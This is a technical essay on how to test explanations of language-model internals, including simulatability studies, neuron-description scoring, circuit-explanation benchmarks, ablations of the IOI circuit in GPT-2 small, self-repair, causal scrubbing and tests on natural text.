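Language models are cheaper than people but may not be a good substitute. In a separate study of yes-or-no questions, Hong and Roth (*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance. The explanations also made them much more confident, raising their average rating from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

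A persuasive but irrelevant detail led some participants to switch from a right prediction to a wrong one. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

Two language models doing the same task gained far more, about 15 points for the stronger and 31 for the weaker. Some of that gain may come from the rules, which let the models decline to guess. Without explanations, the weaker model scored only 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, which is worse than chance. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Results from model predictors are therefore weak evidence about what people can do with an explanation.

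### Simulating neurons

Researchers have applied a form of this test inside models since 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe individual neurons, the single units of an MLP layer. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains the method, one copy of GPT-4 writes a description of what activates a neuron. Another copy, given only the description and new text, predicts how active the neuron will be at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

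This is forward simulation of a single neuron instead of a whole model. A perfect score would show that the description predicts when the neuron is active, but it wouldn't show how the neuron affects the output. Bills and colleagues acknowledged that the descriptions were correlational, that scores fell for larger models, and that many neurons responded to several unrelated things.

The score also depends on the choice of text. Half of the usual test set is passages chosen because they strongly activate the neuron, and the rest is random. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports that correlation on such a mixture fails a basic check of whether a score penalizes descriptions that are too broad.

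Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well one could score without any description. OpenAI's data files for 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL list the five most strongly activating passages first. A rule that used only this order reached a correlation of 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4. Chen found that rule after looking at the data, but fixed a second test in advance. It concerned a newer method called fuzzing, in which a language model is given text with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the description. The software that prepared the texts usually put more marks on the wrong examples than on the right ones. On 500 new features of GPT-2 small, a rule that used only the number of marks scored 0.902, where 0.5 is chance, and the language models scored 0.844.

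When passages were cut at random points to remove the clue about position, one predictor reached an average correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so Chen doesn't conclude that the descriptions are worthless. Comparing against shuffled descriptions is easy and should be standard for circuit accounts too.

### Grading circuit explanations against a reference

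In June 2026, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* introduced AgenticInterpBench, the largest test of written explanations for circuits. It contains 84 small transformers with 163 annotated parts. Each transformer derives from a short program, such as one that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the step that each part carries out is known. An AI agent receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. It has to label each part with one of five roles, describe what the part does, and work out the overall task.

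HYVE, the agent that comes with the benchmark, examines one part at a time. It observes the part's activity, proposes a role, and tests the proposal by intervening on the part. If the result contradicts the proposal, HYVE tries again, up to three times. Two language models then compare its notes and task descriptions with the reference, and the lower of their two scores counts. The table shows HYVE's scores with and without the intervention step.

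| Model running HYVE | Role labels | Notes | Task descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 (0.70 without) | 0.46 (0.45) | 0.63 (0.60) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 (0.73) | 0.58 (0.51) | 0.75 (0.65) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 (0.69) | 0.59 (0.53) | 0.83 (0.69) |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 0.67 (0.68) | 0.25 (0.24) | 0.25 (0.24) |

The label scores look less impressive given that 72 of the 163 parts have the same label, so always choosing that label would score 0.44.

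HYVE's interventions do test predictions, but the same agent designs the test, runs it and judges the result. The tests also varied in quality. Human raters scored GPT-5.4's plans highest, at 1.71 out of 2, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude's attempts succeeded 93% of the time, but its plans scored 1.24.

The final scores instead measure whether the explanation matches the reference, and an agent can produce a match without testing anything. On 31 of the tasks, the general-purpose agent Claude Code and HYVE both scored 0.767 for describing the task correctly. Claude Code intervened on the transformer in only 15 of those tasks, and in four it guessed from the examples without loading the transformer.

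In these transformers the reference is right by construction, so a note that matches it in enough detail should also predict well. In natural models the reference is another researcher's account, so matching it doesn't ensure good predictions. An agent that repeated "Remove all names that are duplicated" would get full marks for IOI, even though GPT-2 small usually chooses the right name when that rule removes every name. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found a similar problem in Pythia-160M. Earlier researchers had labelled one head of its IOI circuit a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

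Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit. It listed most of the heads and their roles without running any experiments. While analysing the circuit earlier, it had not mentioned recognising the task. AgenticInterpBench leaves out IOI for this reason.

### A simulatability study for the IOI account

No published study appears to have measured whether a circuit account helps anyone predict a model's outputs. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly similar test with other tools. They showed an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change some odd behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". Three tools that describe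 a model's internal activity did not improve the agent's predictions.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output identified that part of the prompt as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A circuit account consists mostly of such connections, so it might do better, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test this.

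For IOI, a good test item shows people two versions of a prompt, both with "Mary" as the right answer, and asks in which version GPT-2 small favors "Mary" more strongly. Knowing the right answer doesn't help with this question, and guessing scores 50%. Asking which name the model will predict would be a poor test, because anyone who reads English can answer "Mary". The prompts should come from new templates, and the two logit differences should be at least, say, 0.5 apart so that each item has a clear answer. The researcher must apply this cut-off without looking at which items the account gets right.

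Some pairs should differ in ways the account covers. For example, one version might add a sentence about Mary and the other a sentence about John. Wang and colleagues found that mentioning Mary again makes "Mary" less likely, while someone without the account may well guess the opposite. Other pairs should differ only in the object or in the names used, which are irrelevant according to the account. The account shouldn't help with those pairs, and if it does, the study is leaking information.

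Each participant would first answer half of the items with only a description of the task, then read one of five documents and answer the other half. Participants would read only one document each because remembering one account could affect their answers after reading another.

| Document for the second half | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The task description again | Measures improvement from practice |
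| The published account, with its three steps and table of roles | The test itself |
| A shuffled account, with the same roles given to the wrong classes and the steps scrambled | Controls for length and technical vocabulary |
| A plausible false account | Shows whether readers use what they read |
| One line: "Repeating a name counts against it" | Shows whether the rest of the account adds anything |

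Shuffling only the head numbers would not be enough, because a reader would predict the same outputs whether the Name Mover is head 9.9 or head 3.0.

The false account should fit the original templates but give the opposite prediction on the new prompts. It could state that every mention of a name adds to that name's score, and that the model then cancels the subject of the last clause. This predicts "Mary" on all 15 templates, but it implies that "Mary was tired" should strengthen the preference for "Mary". If readers of this version do worse than the practice group, they are using the document. Otherwise, they may be ignoring it, in which case a low score for the real account is little evidence about its quality.

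The real account passes if its readers improve more than both the practice group and the readers of the shuffled version. If readers of the one-line summary improve just as much, the description of the 26 heads adds nothing to predictions of outputs and could only be useful for predicting the effects of interventions.

The predictors should be people who have never read about IOI. A language model that learned about the circuit in training already has the account in the first phase, which shrinks the gain, and it may silently correct the false version. Disguising the head numbers won't prevent this if the model can identify the circuit from the sentences. Researchers who want to use models as predictors could question them about the circuit beforehand, or use a circuit found after the models' training ended.

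Detecting smaller effects takes more people. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% accuracy, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 385 independent answers per group, or roughly 20 people answering 20 items each. Detecting the difference between 61.4% and 63.4% would require over 9,000 answers per group. Answers from the same person or about the same template are not independent, so the real requirements are higher.

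If the real account does not improve readers' predictions, the researcher should also apply its written rules mechanically to the same items. If the rules score well, the account is predictive but too hard to use, and rewriting it may be enough. If the rules also score badly, the account is wrong or gives too little detail about those prompts.

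## Predicting what happens when parts of the model are removed or swapped

The table of heads in the IOI account should be most useful for predicting the effects of interventions, because a one-line summary such as "Repeating a name counts against it" gives no basis for predicting what happens when head 9.9 is removed or swapped.

### Turning roles into predictions

A prediction about an ablation has to specify which part of the model changes and at which token, in which direction and how far the result will move, and what will stay the same. Here is one reading of the IOI account in that form.

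| Part ablated | Predicted logit difference | What should stay intact |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers at END | Falls to about 0 | Skills that don't involve copying a name |
| S-Inhibition heads at END | Falls to 0 or below, since S occurs twice | The Name Movers still copy names, but no longer favour IO |
| Duplicate Token heads at S2 | Falls | Answers to prompts where no name repeats |
| Duplicate Token heads anywhere else | No change | Everything in the IOI task |
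| Negative Name Movers at END | Rises | The choice of name on most prompts |
| Backup Name Movers alone | Little change | Everything in the IOI task |

An explanation deserves no credit for predicting a result that the model's architecture guarantees. For example, ablating a head in layer 9 can't change where a head in layer 7 attends, because information only flows from earlier layers to later ones.

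The researcher should fix the type of ablation in advance, since the size of an effect depends on it, and then run the intact and altered models on the same held-out prompts. Three scores are useful:

- **Sign:** how often the result moves in the predicted direction.
- **Rank correlation:** whether the parts predicted to matter most do matter most, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.
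- **Absolute error:** how far the predictions are from the results on average, compared with the error from predicting no effect for anything.

The no-effect baseline matters because most of a model's heads do little in any one task. Someone who predicts that nothing will change for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small will usually be close.

To illustrate the scoring, the table compares the logit differences that Wang and colleagues measured after swaps on the S-Inhibition heads with the predictions of their formula, 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name. Without a swap, the logit difference is 3.55.

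| Signals after the swap | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Right position, random name | 2.31 | 2.45 |
| Right position, inverted name | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Inverted position, right name | −1.32 | −0.99 |
| Inverted position, random name | −2.31 | −1.96 |
| Both inverted | −3.30 | −3.16 |

The formula correctly predicts the direction of every effect and the order of the five results. Its average error is 0.28, compared with 3.93 for the no-effect baseline. Because the formula was fitted, a fairer test is to predict the combined swap from the two separate ones. Inverting the position alone lowers the logit difference by 4.54, and inverting the name alone lowers it by 1.78. If the effects are additive, inverting both should give a logit difference of −2.77, which is reasonably close to the measured −3.16.

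The account also correctly predicted that some changes would have little effect. If the Duplicate Token and Induction heads pass on a position and not a name, replacing their outputs with those from a prompt with different names in the same places should matter little. Doing so caused less than 8% of the drop that came from patching the S-Inhibition heads, whereas outputs with an altered position caused at least 88%. The logit difference also barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, when the team took the S-Inhibition signal from prompts with longer openings but the same distance between S1 and S2, so the position signal seems to be relative.

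### A formula tested on new data

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, repeated the swaps on a new set of IOI prompts and fitted the formula again:

logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005 × position + 0.768 × name

As before, an inverted signal counts as −1. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a researcher can invert only the position by running the model on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", recording the outputs of the four S-Inhibition heads at the last token, and inserting them into the run on the original prompt. The name to avoid is still John, but the position to avoid is now the first one, which Mary occupies in the original prompt. The formula gives 0.048 − 2.005 + 0.768 = −1.189, so the model should now rank "John" above "Mary". The formula gives 2.821 without a swap,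 1.285 with only the name inverted, and −2.725 with both inverted.

The 2022 formula would have predicted all four values to within 0.6 logits. This is a good result for a numerical claim about a model's internals, although the new prompts closely resembled the old ones.

Mueller and colleagues went further than the 2022 study by trying to locate the two signals separately. Searching over whole heads, they chose heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 for position and head 8.10 for the name. The mean squared error between the formula and the altered model was 2.45 for position and 2.82 for the name. A method that learned directions within the heads' outputs, using the formula as its training signal, reduced these errors to 2.20 and 2.08. Treating head 7.3 as the only carrier of position gave an error of 12.03.

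A squared error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.4 logits. Inverting the name should change the logit difference by only 1.54, so the prediction for the name is rough on individual prompts. The prediction for position is much better relative to the size of the change, with a typical miss of about 1.5 logits on an expected change of 4.01.

Some of this error is unavoidable because the formula gives the same number for every prompt, while the model's normal logit difference varies by roughly 30% from prompt to prompt. This variation might account for about a third of the squared error. The benchmark's IOI results would be easier to judge if they included a no-effect baseline. Mueller and colleagues also removed the prompts that the model gets wrong, so the test doesn't cover the model's errors.

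### Removing the Name Movers

The prediction in the first row of the table fails badly. According to the account, the Name Movers write the answer, but when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.38. Predicting a logit difference of zero would have missed by about 3.38, and the no-effect baseline by 0.18.

Path patching had still shown that each Name Mover has a large direct effect in the intact model. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logits, and path patching measures it by holding the other heads fixed. The knockout measured the total effect, which also includes how later parts of the model respond. On its own, the explanation "these heads write the answer" is unclear about which of the two effects it predicts.

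After the knockout, other heads began to write the answer, and the team added eight of them to the circuit as Backup Name Movers. They included every head that had no other role and an effect above 2%, a cut-off they called arbitrary. Before the knockout, these eight heads had little in common. Four behaved much like Name Movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended more to S1 and favoured the wrong name, and one attended to S2. After the knockout, the Negative Name Movers also pushed less against the right answer, and one of them, 10.7, began to support it.

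The description "take over the copying when an experimenter removes the Name Movers" summarizes this result well, but the team wrote it afterwards, so the result can't count as a successful prediction. The description would be more useful if it implied how much each backup head contributes when only one or two Name Movers are missing, or which prompts the backups fail on.

The MLP layers show a similar pattern. The model still did well when the team removed any one of them except the first, but removing all the later layers together made it give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. That removal should have been fairly harmless if the individual effects added up. Since the effects of the S-Inhibition swaps do roughly add up, a researcher should test combinations before assuming either result.

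### Completeness

The backup heads are also a problem for faithfulness. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for a task, and either is enough. A circuit containing one of them would be perfectly faithful and would still leave out half of the explanation. To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues proposed a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results:

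incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

K is any set of heads from the circuit, and F is again the mean logit difference. In the example with two mechanisms, removing the known one leaves the circuit with no mechanism, while the model still has the other, so the gap in F between them is large. In effect, the test uses the circuit to predict how the model will respond to ablation.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the team could try only a few. They removed ten random subsets, each class of heads, and ten subsets built by a greedy search, which added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random subsets and the classes gave small gaps, but the greedy search found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference of 3.56.

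The circuit does well when a whole class of heads is missing, which is evidence in its favour. The smaller circuit without backup heads failed this part of the test, even though it was slightly more faithful. But the greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits, so adding the backups didn't fix the worst case. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team couldn't interpret them. Someone using the circuit to predict the effect of an arbitrary combination of ablations could therefore be wrong by almost the full size of the behaviour.

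### Self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that this kind of compensation is not peculiar to IOI. They replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from unrelated text, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. They then compared the change in the correct next token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect:

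self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3, the part of the expected drop that did not occur. In Pythia-1B, tested on a million tokens of ordinary text, many heads showed some self-repair. Across the models, it was common in the later layers. Ablating a head in an early layer often made later parts of the model do worse, so the total effect was larger than the direct effect.

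Self-repair was also erratic. For the same head, the model made up for most of the loss on some tokens and almost none on others. Sometimes it overcorrected, and the ablation improved the prediction. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the direct effect was not clearly related to what happened after the ablation. A rule such as "later parts make up for 70% of the loss" would not predict individual results.

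One cause is surprisingly simple. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number, S, that is proportional to its overall size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it but this step:

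change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling alone makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. It matters less for a logit difference, because the same ratio would add only 0.07 to the IOI logit difference of 3.56.

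Another cause is a small set of MLP neurons that normally cancel part of the output of earlier components. When that output is removed, the neurons stop cancelling it. Some attention heads do something similar, called copy suppression, which seems to explain part of the backup behaviour in IOI.

A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that a part is unimportant. The best approach is to predict the direct and total effects separately, and to report the average of each and how much it varies between prompts. An account that predicts only the direct effects correctly may describe the intact model well but leave out how the model responds to damage. Anyone who wants to use the account to switch off a behaviour needs correct predictions of the total effects.

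### Causal scrubbing

In the tests described so far, the researcher chooses which interventions to run. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, derives them automatically from the explanation being tested. An explanation implies which inputs are interchangeable at each part of the model. For example, if a head only detects whether a name has occurred before, its output on one prompt should work just as well in any other prompt where the answer is the same.

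The algorithm works as follows:

1. Write the account as a graph in which each node computes a stated feature, and match each node to a part of the model.
2. Pick a reference input, and use its correct answer for scoring.
3. Working back from the output, choose a random new input for each matched part, on which the stated feature has the same value as before. Compute the part's output from that input, applying the same rule to the parts that feed into it.
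4. For parts that the account leaves out, use their outputs on a random input.
5. Repeat for many reference inputs and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

Suppose that, according to an explanation of a small model, part A checks only whether the first number in the input is above 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass this check, so swapping A's output between them should not affect performance. If it does, A depends on something else or the explanation has left something out.

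Redwood Research prefers resampling to zero or mean ablation because it keeps a part's output realistic while removing its connection to the current input. In its hypothetical example, which resembles the backup heads, a model normally uses one module but has learned to switch to another when the first stops giving a signal. Mean ablation triggers the switch, so the first module looks unimportant. Resampling gives the model a normal-looking but wrong signal, and its performance drops. Resampling doesn't entirely prevent self-repair, though, as Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even with resample ablation.

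### Scrubbing a bracket checker

Redwood tried the method on a transformer with three layers and two heads per layer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The transformer classified 99.99% of Redwood's random strings correctly. According to Redwood, heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string has as many opening as closing brackets and starts with an opening one, and head 2.1 checks that no bracket closes before it has opened.

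The score is the share of loss recovered, where loss measures how wrong the model's probabilities are. The intact model scores 100%, and the same model with its outputs shuffled among the inputs scores 0%.

| Claim | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 1.0 and 2.0 compare the counts; 2.1 checks the nesting | 88% |
| As above, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check the first bracket | 93% |
| 1.0 and 2.0 get their information through head 0.0 | 88% |
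| The same, with head 0.0's output taken from a random string | 84% |
| 2.1 combines a separate nesting check at each position | 77% |
| The same, with a more accurate version of the check | 84% |
| Detailed claims about 2.0 and 2.1 combined | 72% |

The high-level claims scored 88–93% and the most detailed combination 72%, so the account became less accurate as it became more specific. But a rule that ignores the string would score about 87%. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so always giving a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57, compared with 4.30 for shuffled outputs. The first claim barely beats this rule, and the most detailed combination does far worse.

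The researchers acknowledged that they should have included this comparison, but said that the scrubbed model remains very confident, so every mistake adds a lot to the loss, and that adjusting its confidence would probably improve its score greatly. That seems reasonable. In one of the tests that recovered about 87–88% of the loss, the scrubbed model classified 87% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Both baselines should be in the table.

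Another weakness is that a claim can score well despite leaving something out. The first claim scored 88% without including the check on the first bracket, because equal counts and a correct first bracket often go together. The score can also rise without the claim getting better. When the researchers made the claim about head 2.1 more specific by drawing some of its inputs from separate strings, the score rose from 77% to 84%. They didn't see this as an improvement, because mixing the inputs had apparently diluted a signal that the claim failed to explain. They suggest letting an opponent choose among all the swaps that the claim allows, which would have brought the score back to 77%.

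### Scrubbing the IOI circuit

One of the people who found the IOI circuit later tested it with causal scrubbing. They kept the paths between heads that the circuit specifies and fed every other path a prompt from the same template with random names. When every path could pass through all the MLP layers, the logit difference was 1.854, about 50% of its original value. A stricter version that kept only direct connections between heads inside the circuit gave 0.831, or 22%. Both percentages are lower than the 87% found earlier with mean ablation.

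The gap likely has two causes. Random names give the rest of the model a misleading signal, whereas an average gives it a neutral one. Scrubbing also removes routes that the original test left open, such as the one that lets Name Movers read the Induction heads' output directly.

The results varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 2.127 in both versions. If the distribution was roughly bell-shaped, the scrubbed model would give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on about a fifth of prompts in the first version and a third in the second. The intact model does so on 0.7%. With only 100 prompts, the first version's average is uncertain by about 0.4 either way. The researcher concluded that the circuit was still one of the best small sets of paths for explaining IOI, but that many other paths mattered and the explanation was worse than the faithfulness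 score had suggested.

This tested the circuit's wiring more than the explanation of the circuit. The paths inside the circuit always received the correct prompt, so the test didn't check whether inputs that should be equivalent really are.

### Does the damage stay within the task?

An ablation that has the predicted effect on IOI does not support the account if it would have damaged almost any other task as much. Li and Subramani measured this with a specificity gap, the loss of accuracy on a task from ablating its own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the circuits of five other tasks. They found the circuits with two automated methods, EAP-IG and the newer RelP.

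| Units in the circuit | Gap with EAP-IG (points) | Gap with RelP (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

For most tasks, ablating a circuit of heads and MLP blocks did more damage than ablating random parts of the same number and type, so the circuits passed this common test. But their parts were important for nearly everything the model did. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts. Fourteen of these were MLP blocks, and one of the three shared heads mostly attended to the start of the text.

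The neuron circuits were specific but unstable across prompts. With EAP-IG, neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's single-prompt circuits made up a median of only 3.9% of each circuit, compared with 88.6% for circuits of heads and MLP blocks. Ablating the IOI neuron circuit, however, left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Overall results were similar with zero and mean ablation.

These findings may not apply to the original IOI circuit, which contains only attention heads, each at a particular position, but they show why the table of predictions needs a column for what should stay intact. The IOI account includes some general-purpose heads, and two of its Induction heads also continue repeated sequences of random tokens. Ablating those two heads at every position should therefore harm that ability as well as IOI, but it should harm subject-verb agreement no more than ablating two random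 heads in the same layers would.

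## Testing an account on naturally occurring text

Nearly every test of the IOI account has used sentences that researchers wrote or generated for the purpose. GPT-2 small was trained on web pages, so an account of how it chooses a name should also hold for naturally occurring sentences.

Real text doesn't guarantee a fair test, because every corpus (collection of texts) has its own topics and style. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) credits Bolukbasi and colleagues with an early warning about this. In 2021, they described an "interpretability illusion" in the Google language model BERT, where a neuron could seem to encode one simple concept in one corpus and something different in another. They attributed the illusion to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and to the narrow range of English that common corpora cover.

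The 2024 paper tried to avoid the illusion by checking that each neuron's most strongly activating text came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large and varied text collection. It acknowledged that a neuron might still reach its maximum in only one kind of text, and it did not study weaker activations. A corpus test of a circuit account should likewise use at least two sources, such as news and fiction, and report the results for each separately.

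### What changes without templates

Here is an invented but realistic example: "Sarah Whitfield and her brother Daniel inherited the farm in 1987. Six years later, Daniel sold his share to". It has the structure of an IOI prompt, with Daniel as S and Sarah as IO, but it causes four problems that the templates avoid.

The first is position. The IOI circuit includes each head only at particular tokens, so a researcher has to locate S2 before ablating anything there. Wang and colleagues marked five single-token roles by hand in all their templates (IO, S1, the token after S1, S2 and END). In a corpus, a name may take up several tokens, and any number of words may separate the roles.

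Ignoring position is a poor solution because positive and negative effects at different positions can cancel out. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) ranked the connections in GPT-2 small by their importance for IOI, once with this cancellation and once without it. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, whereas rankings made by a single method on different samples of the data disagreed on only 3.9%.

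Their solution is a schema, a list of labelled spans that every example shares. In a sentence about how long something lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject, although one is longer. The researcher adds up a connection's effects within each span, then averages across sentences. Language models can write and apply these schemas about as well as people can, judging by the faithfulness of the resulting circuits. But the method assumes that the spans come in the same order in every sentence, so a sentence that orders them differently, such as "Daniel sold Sarah his share", would need a different schema.

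The second problem is choosing what to replace a head's output with during ablation. Wang and colleagues used each head's average output over sentences from the same template, because the word at a given position might be a verb in one template and a noun in another. Zhang and colleagues still used template-matched averages in September 2026. The Whitfield sentence has no template, and an average over the whole corpus would remove the grammar along with the names. The ablated model might then no longer expect a name after "to". In that case, we would learn little from a low score about how the model chooses between two names.

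Third, several behaviours can contribute to the same prediction. If an earlier paragraph contains "sold his share to Sarah", the model can copy the name from there without identifying the recipient. It may also use stored information about the people, or continue a common phrase. The IOI account could correctly describe one mechanism and still lead to a wrong prediction because another mechanism had more influence.

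Finally, the right answer may be unclear. Daniel could have sold his share to Sarah, to "his sister" or to a neighbour. The account also does not give a single answer for this sentence. "Whitfield" is also a name and occurs only once, so dropping the repeated name leaves both "Sarah" and "Whitfield".

### A procedure for IOI

A corpus test needs more preparation than a template test, and most of the decisions have to come before anyone runs the model.

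1. Choose the corpora and write a search rule that uses only the text before the answer. For IOI, the rule might require two people's names, one of them repeated as the subject of a verb such as "gave", "sold" or "handed", with the passage ending at "to".
2. Draw documents at random and take the first match in each.
3. Have two people independently label S1, S2, IO and END without seeing the model's output. Put passages on which they disagree, or which have no clear recipient, in a separate group.
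4. Make a set of replacement sentences for each passage.
5. Record the predictions of the account and its rivals, run the model on every passage, and report how many passages dropped out at each step.

The search rule should not require the author's next word to be the recipient's name, because that would remove the unclear cases and make the behaviour look more regular than it is. The researcher can record the actual next word separately and still score the logit difference between the two names. If a name has several tokens, its score should be the probability of the whole name.

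One way to get replacement values is to treat each passage as its own template. Sarah and the two occurrences of Daniel become three unrelated names, as in "Laura Whitfield and her brother Peter inherited the farm in 1987. Six years later, Mark sold his share to". Averaging over a hundred such versions, all using names with the same number of tokens as the originals, gives a value for each head at each position. This keeps the grammar and removes the repetition, as Wang and colleagues' averages did. The altered passages are a little odd, since Mark is never introduced, so the test is worth repeating with values from other corpus passages.

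Taking one passage per document keeps a single long article from dominating the results. With 200 independent passages, a success rate of about 80% is uncertain by 5.5 percentage points either way. The researcher should also keep the passages on which the model chooses S, because they are needed to test whether an account predicts errors. In their first experiment, on dates, Haklay and colleagues kept only prompts with valid predictions, which is reasonable for finding a circuit but makes that test impossible.

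Averages can also mislead. The informal note *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* warns that the choice of dataset can make a claim about an intervention look true. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 4 on 30 passages and raises it by 1 on the other 70. The average falls by 0.5, which seems to confirm that the head supports the right name, although the ablation had the opposite effect on most passages. If fewer than 20 of the 100 passages showed the drop, the average would rise and the conclusion would reverse. Reporting the share of passages on which the logit difference fell, as predicted, would reveal the problem.

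One advantage of scoring on natural text is that always answering IO would probably do worse there than on the templates, so an account would have more room to beat that baseline.

### No corpus test of the whole account

No published study appears to have tested the whole IOI account on sentences from a corpus. The 2026 studies use more varied prompts, but they still generate them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* used 15 wordings in two name orders. *Beyond Patching* (November 2026) gives every IOI prompt 15 paraphrases, but the prompts come from seven base templates. The prompts with a second or third "Mary" are difficult for the account to explain, but they are also artificial.

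Some tasks seem easier to test on natural text than others. Shi and colleagues tested an induction circuit on 40 passages of 300 tokens from OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the web text that GPT-2 was trained on, but in the same study they used constructed sentences for IOI. Induction only needs a repeated sequence, which is easy to find automatically, whereas an IOI passage needs two people, a transfer between them, and a repeated name where most writers would use "he" or "she".

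The best available hint about how an IOI circuit might do on natural text comes from prompt variants that change one thing at a time. In one set of results from Rai and colleagues, a circuit found on ordinary two-person prompts had a faithfulness of 0.94 on those prompts, 0.95 on prompts with filler, 0.83 on passive sentences, and 0.77 on prompts with a third person. Real passages often combine such changes, and nobody knows whether the losses would add up.

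Researchers have, however, tested accounts of other circuits, and of one head in the IOI circuit, on natural text.

### Induction heads: a good story that explained 35%

The usual account of induction, one of the simplest in the field, is that when token A is followed by token B and A appears again later in the text, the model predicts B. Redwood Research tested this account on a small attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads each.

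Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The model splits the surname into "D", "urs" and "ley". According to the account:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer records, at "ley", that the token before it was "urs".
2. At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer searches for a position with that record and attends to "ley".
3. The induction head copies "ley" to the output.

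The test text came from OpenWebText. The researchers listed tokens after which induction tends to help much more than knowing which token usually comes next, and kept only the predictions that followed a listed token. They chose these predictions without looking at the next token or checking whether induction helped in each case. This is a good way to filter because it concentrates on relevant text without selecting the successes. The results apply only to predictions that follow the listed tokens.

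The intact model's loss on this text was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received unrelated text. The difference of 0.053 is the heads' contribution. Each score is the share of that difference that remains after causal scrubbing, which replaces whatever the account treats as irrelevant with values from other text. "Explaining 35% of the loss" therefore means 35% of 0.053, not of the model's total loss.

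The account makes one claim about each of the induction head's three inputs. The head's values (what it copies) and queries (what it looks for) should depend only on the token at their own position. Its keys (what it matches against) should depend only on the previous-token head. The table shows the score when the researchers imposed each claim alone and then all three together.

| Version of the account | Values | Queries | Keys | All three |
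|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads as they are | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces three of those heads with a simple rule | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |

In every row, the last figure is within two points of the product of the other three. For the simple account, that product is 0.90 × 0.51 × 0.79 = 0.36. Errors in separate steps compound, so an account can be mostly wrong as a whole even when each part looks mostly right. Testing only the parts would have made the simple account look much better.

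Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current or previous token, which changes how the model represents that token in a fairly constant way. The first refinement accounts for this change. The second lets the head use more context. In the example, both "D" and "urs" match, and two matching tokens are better evidence of a repeated name than one.

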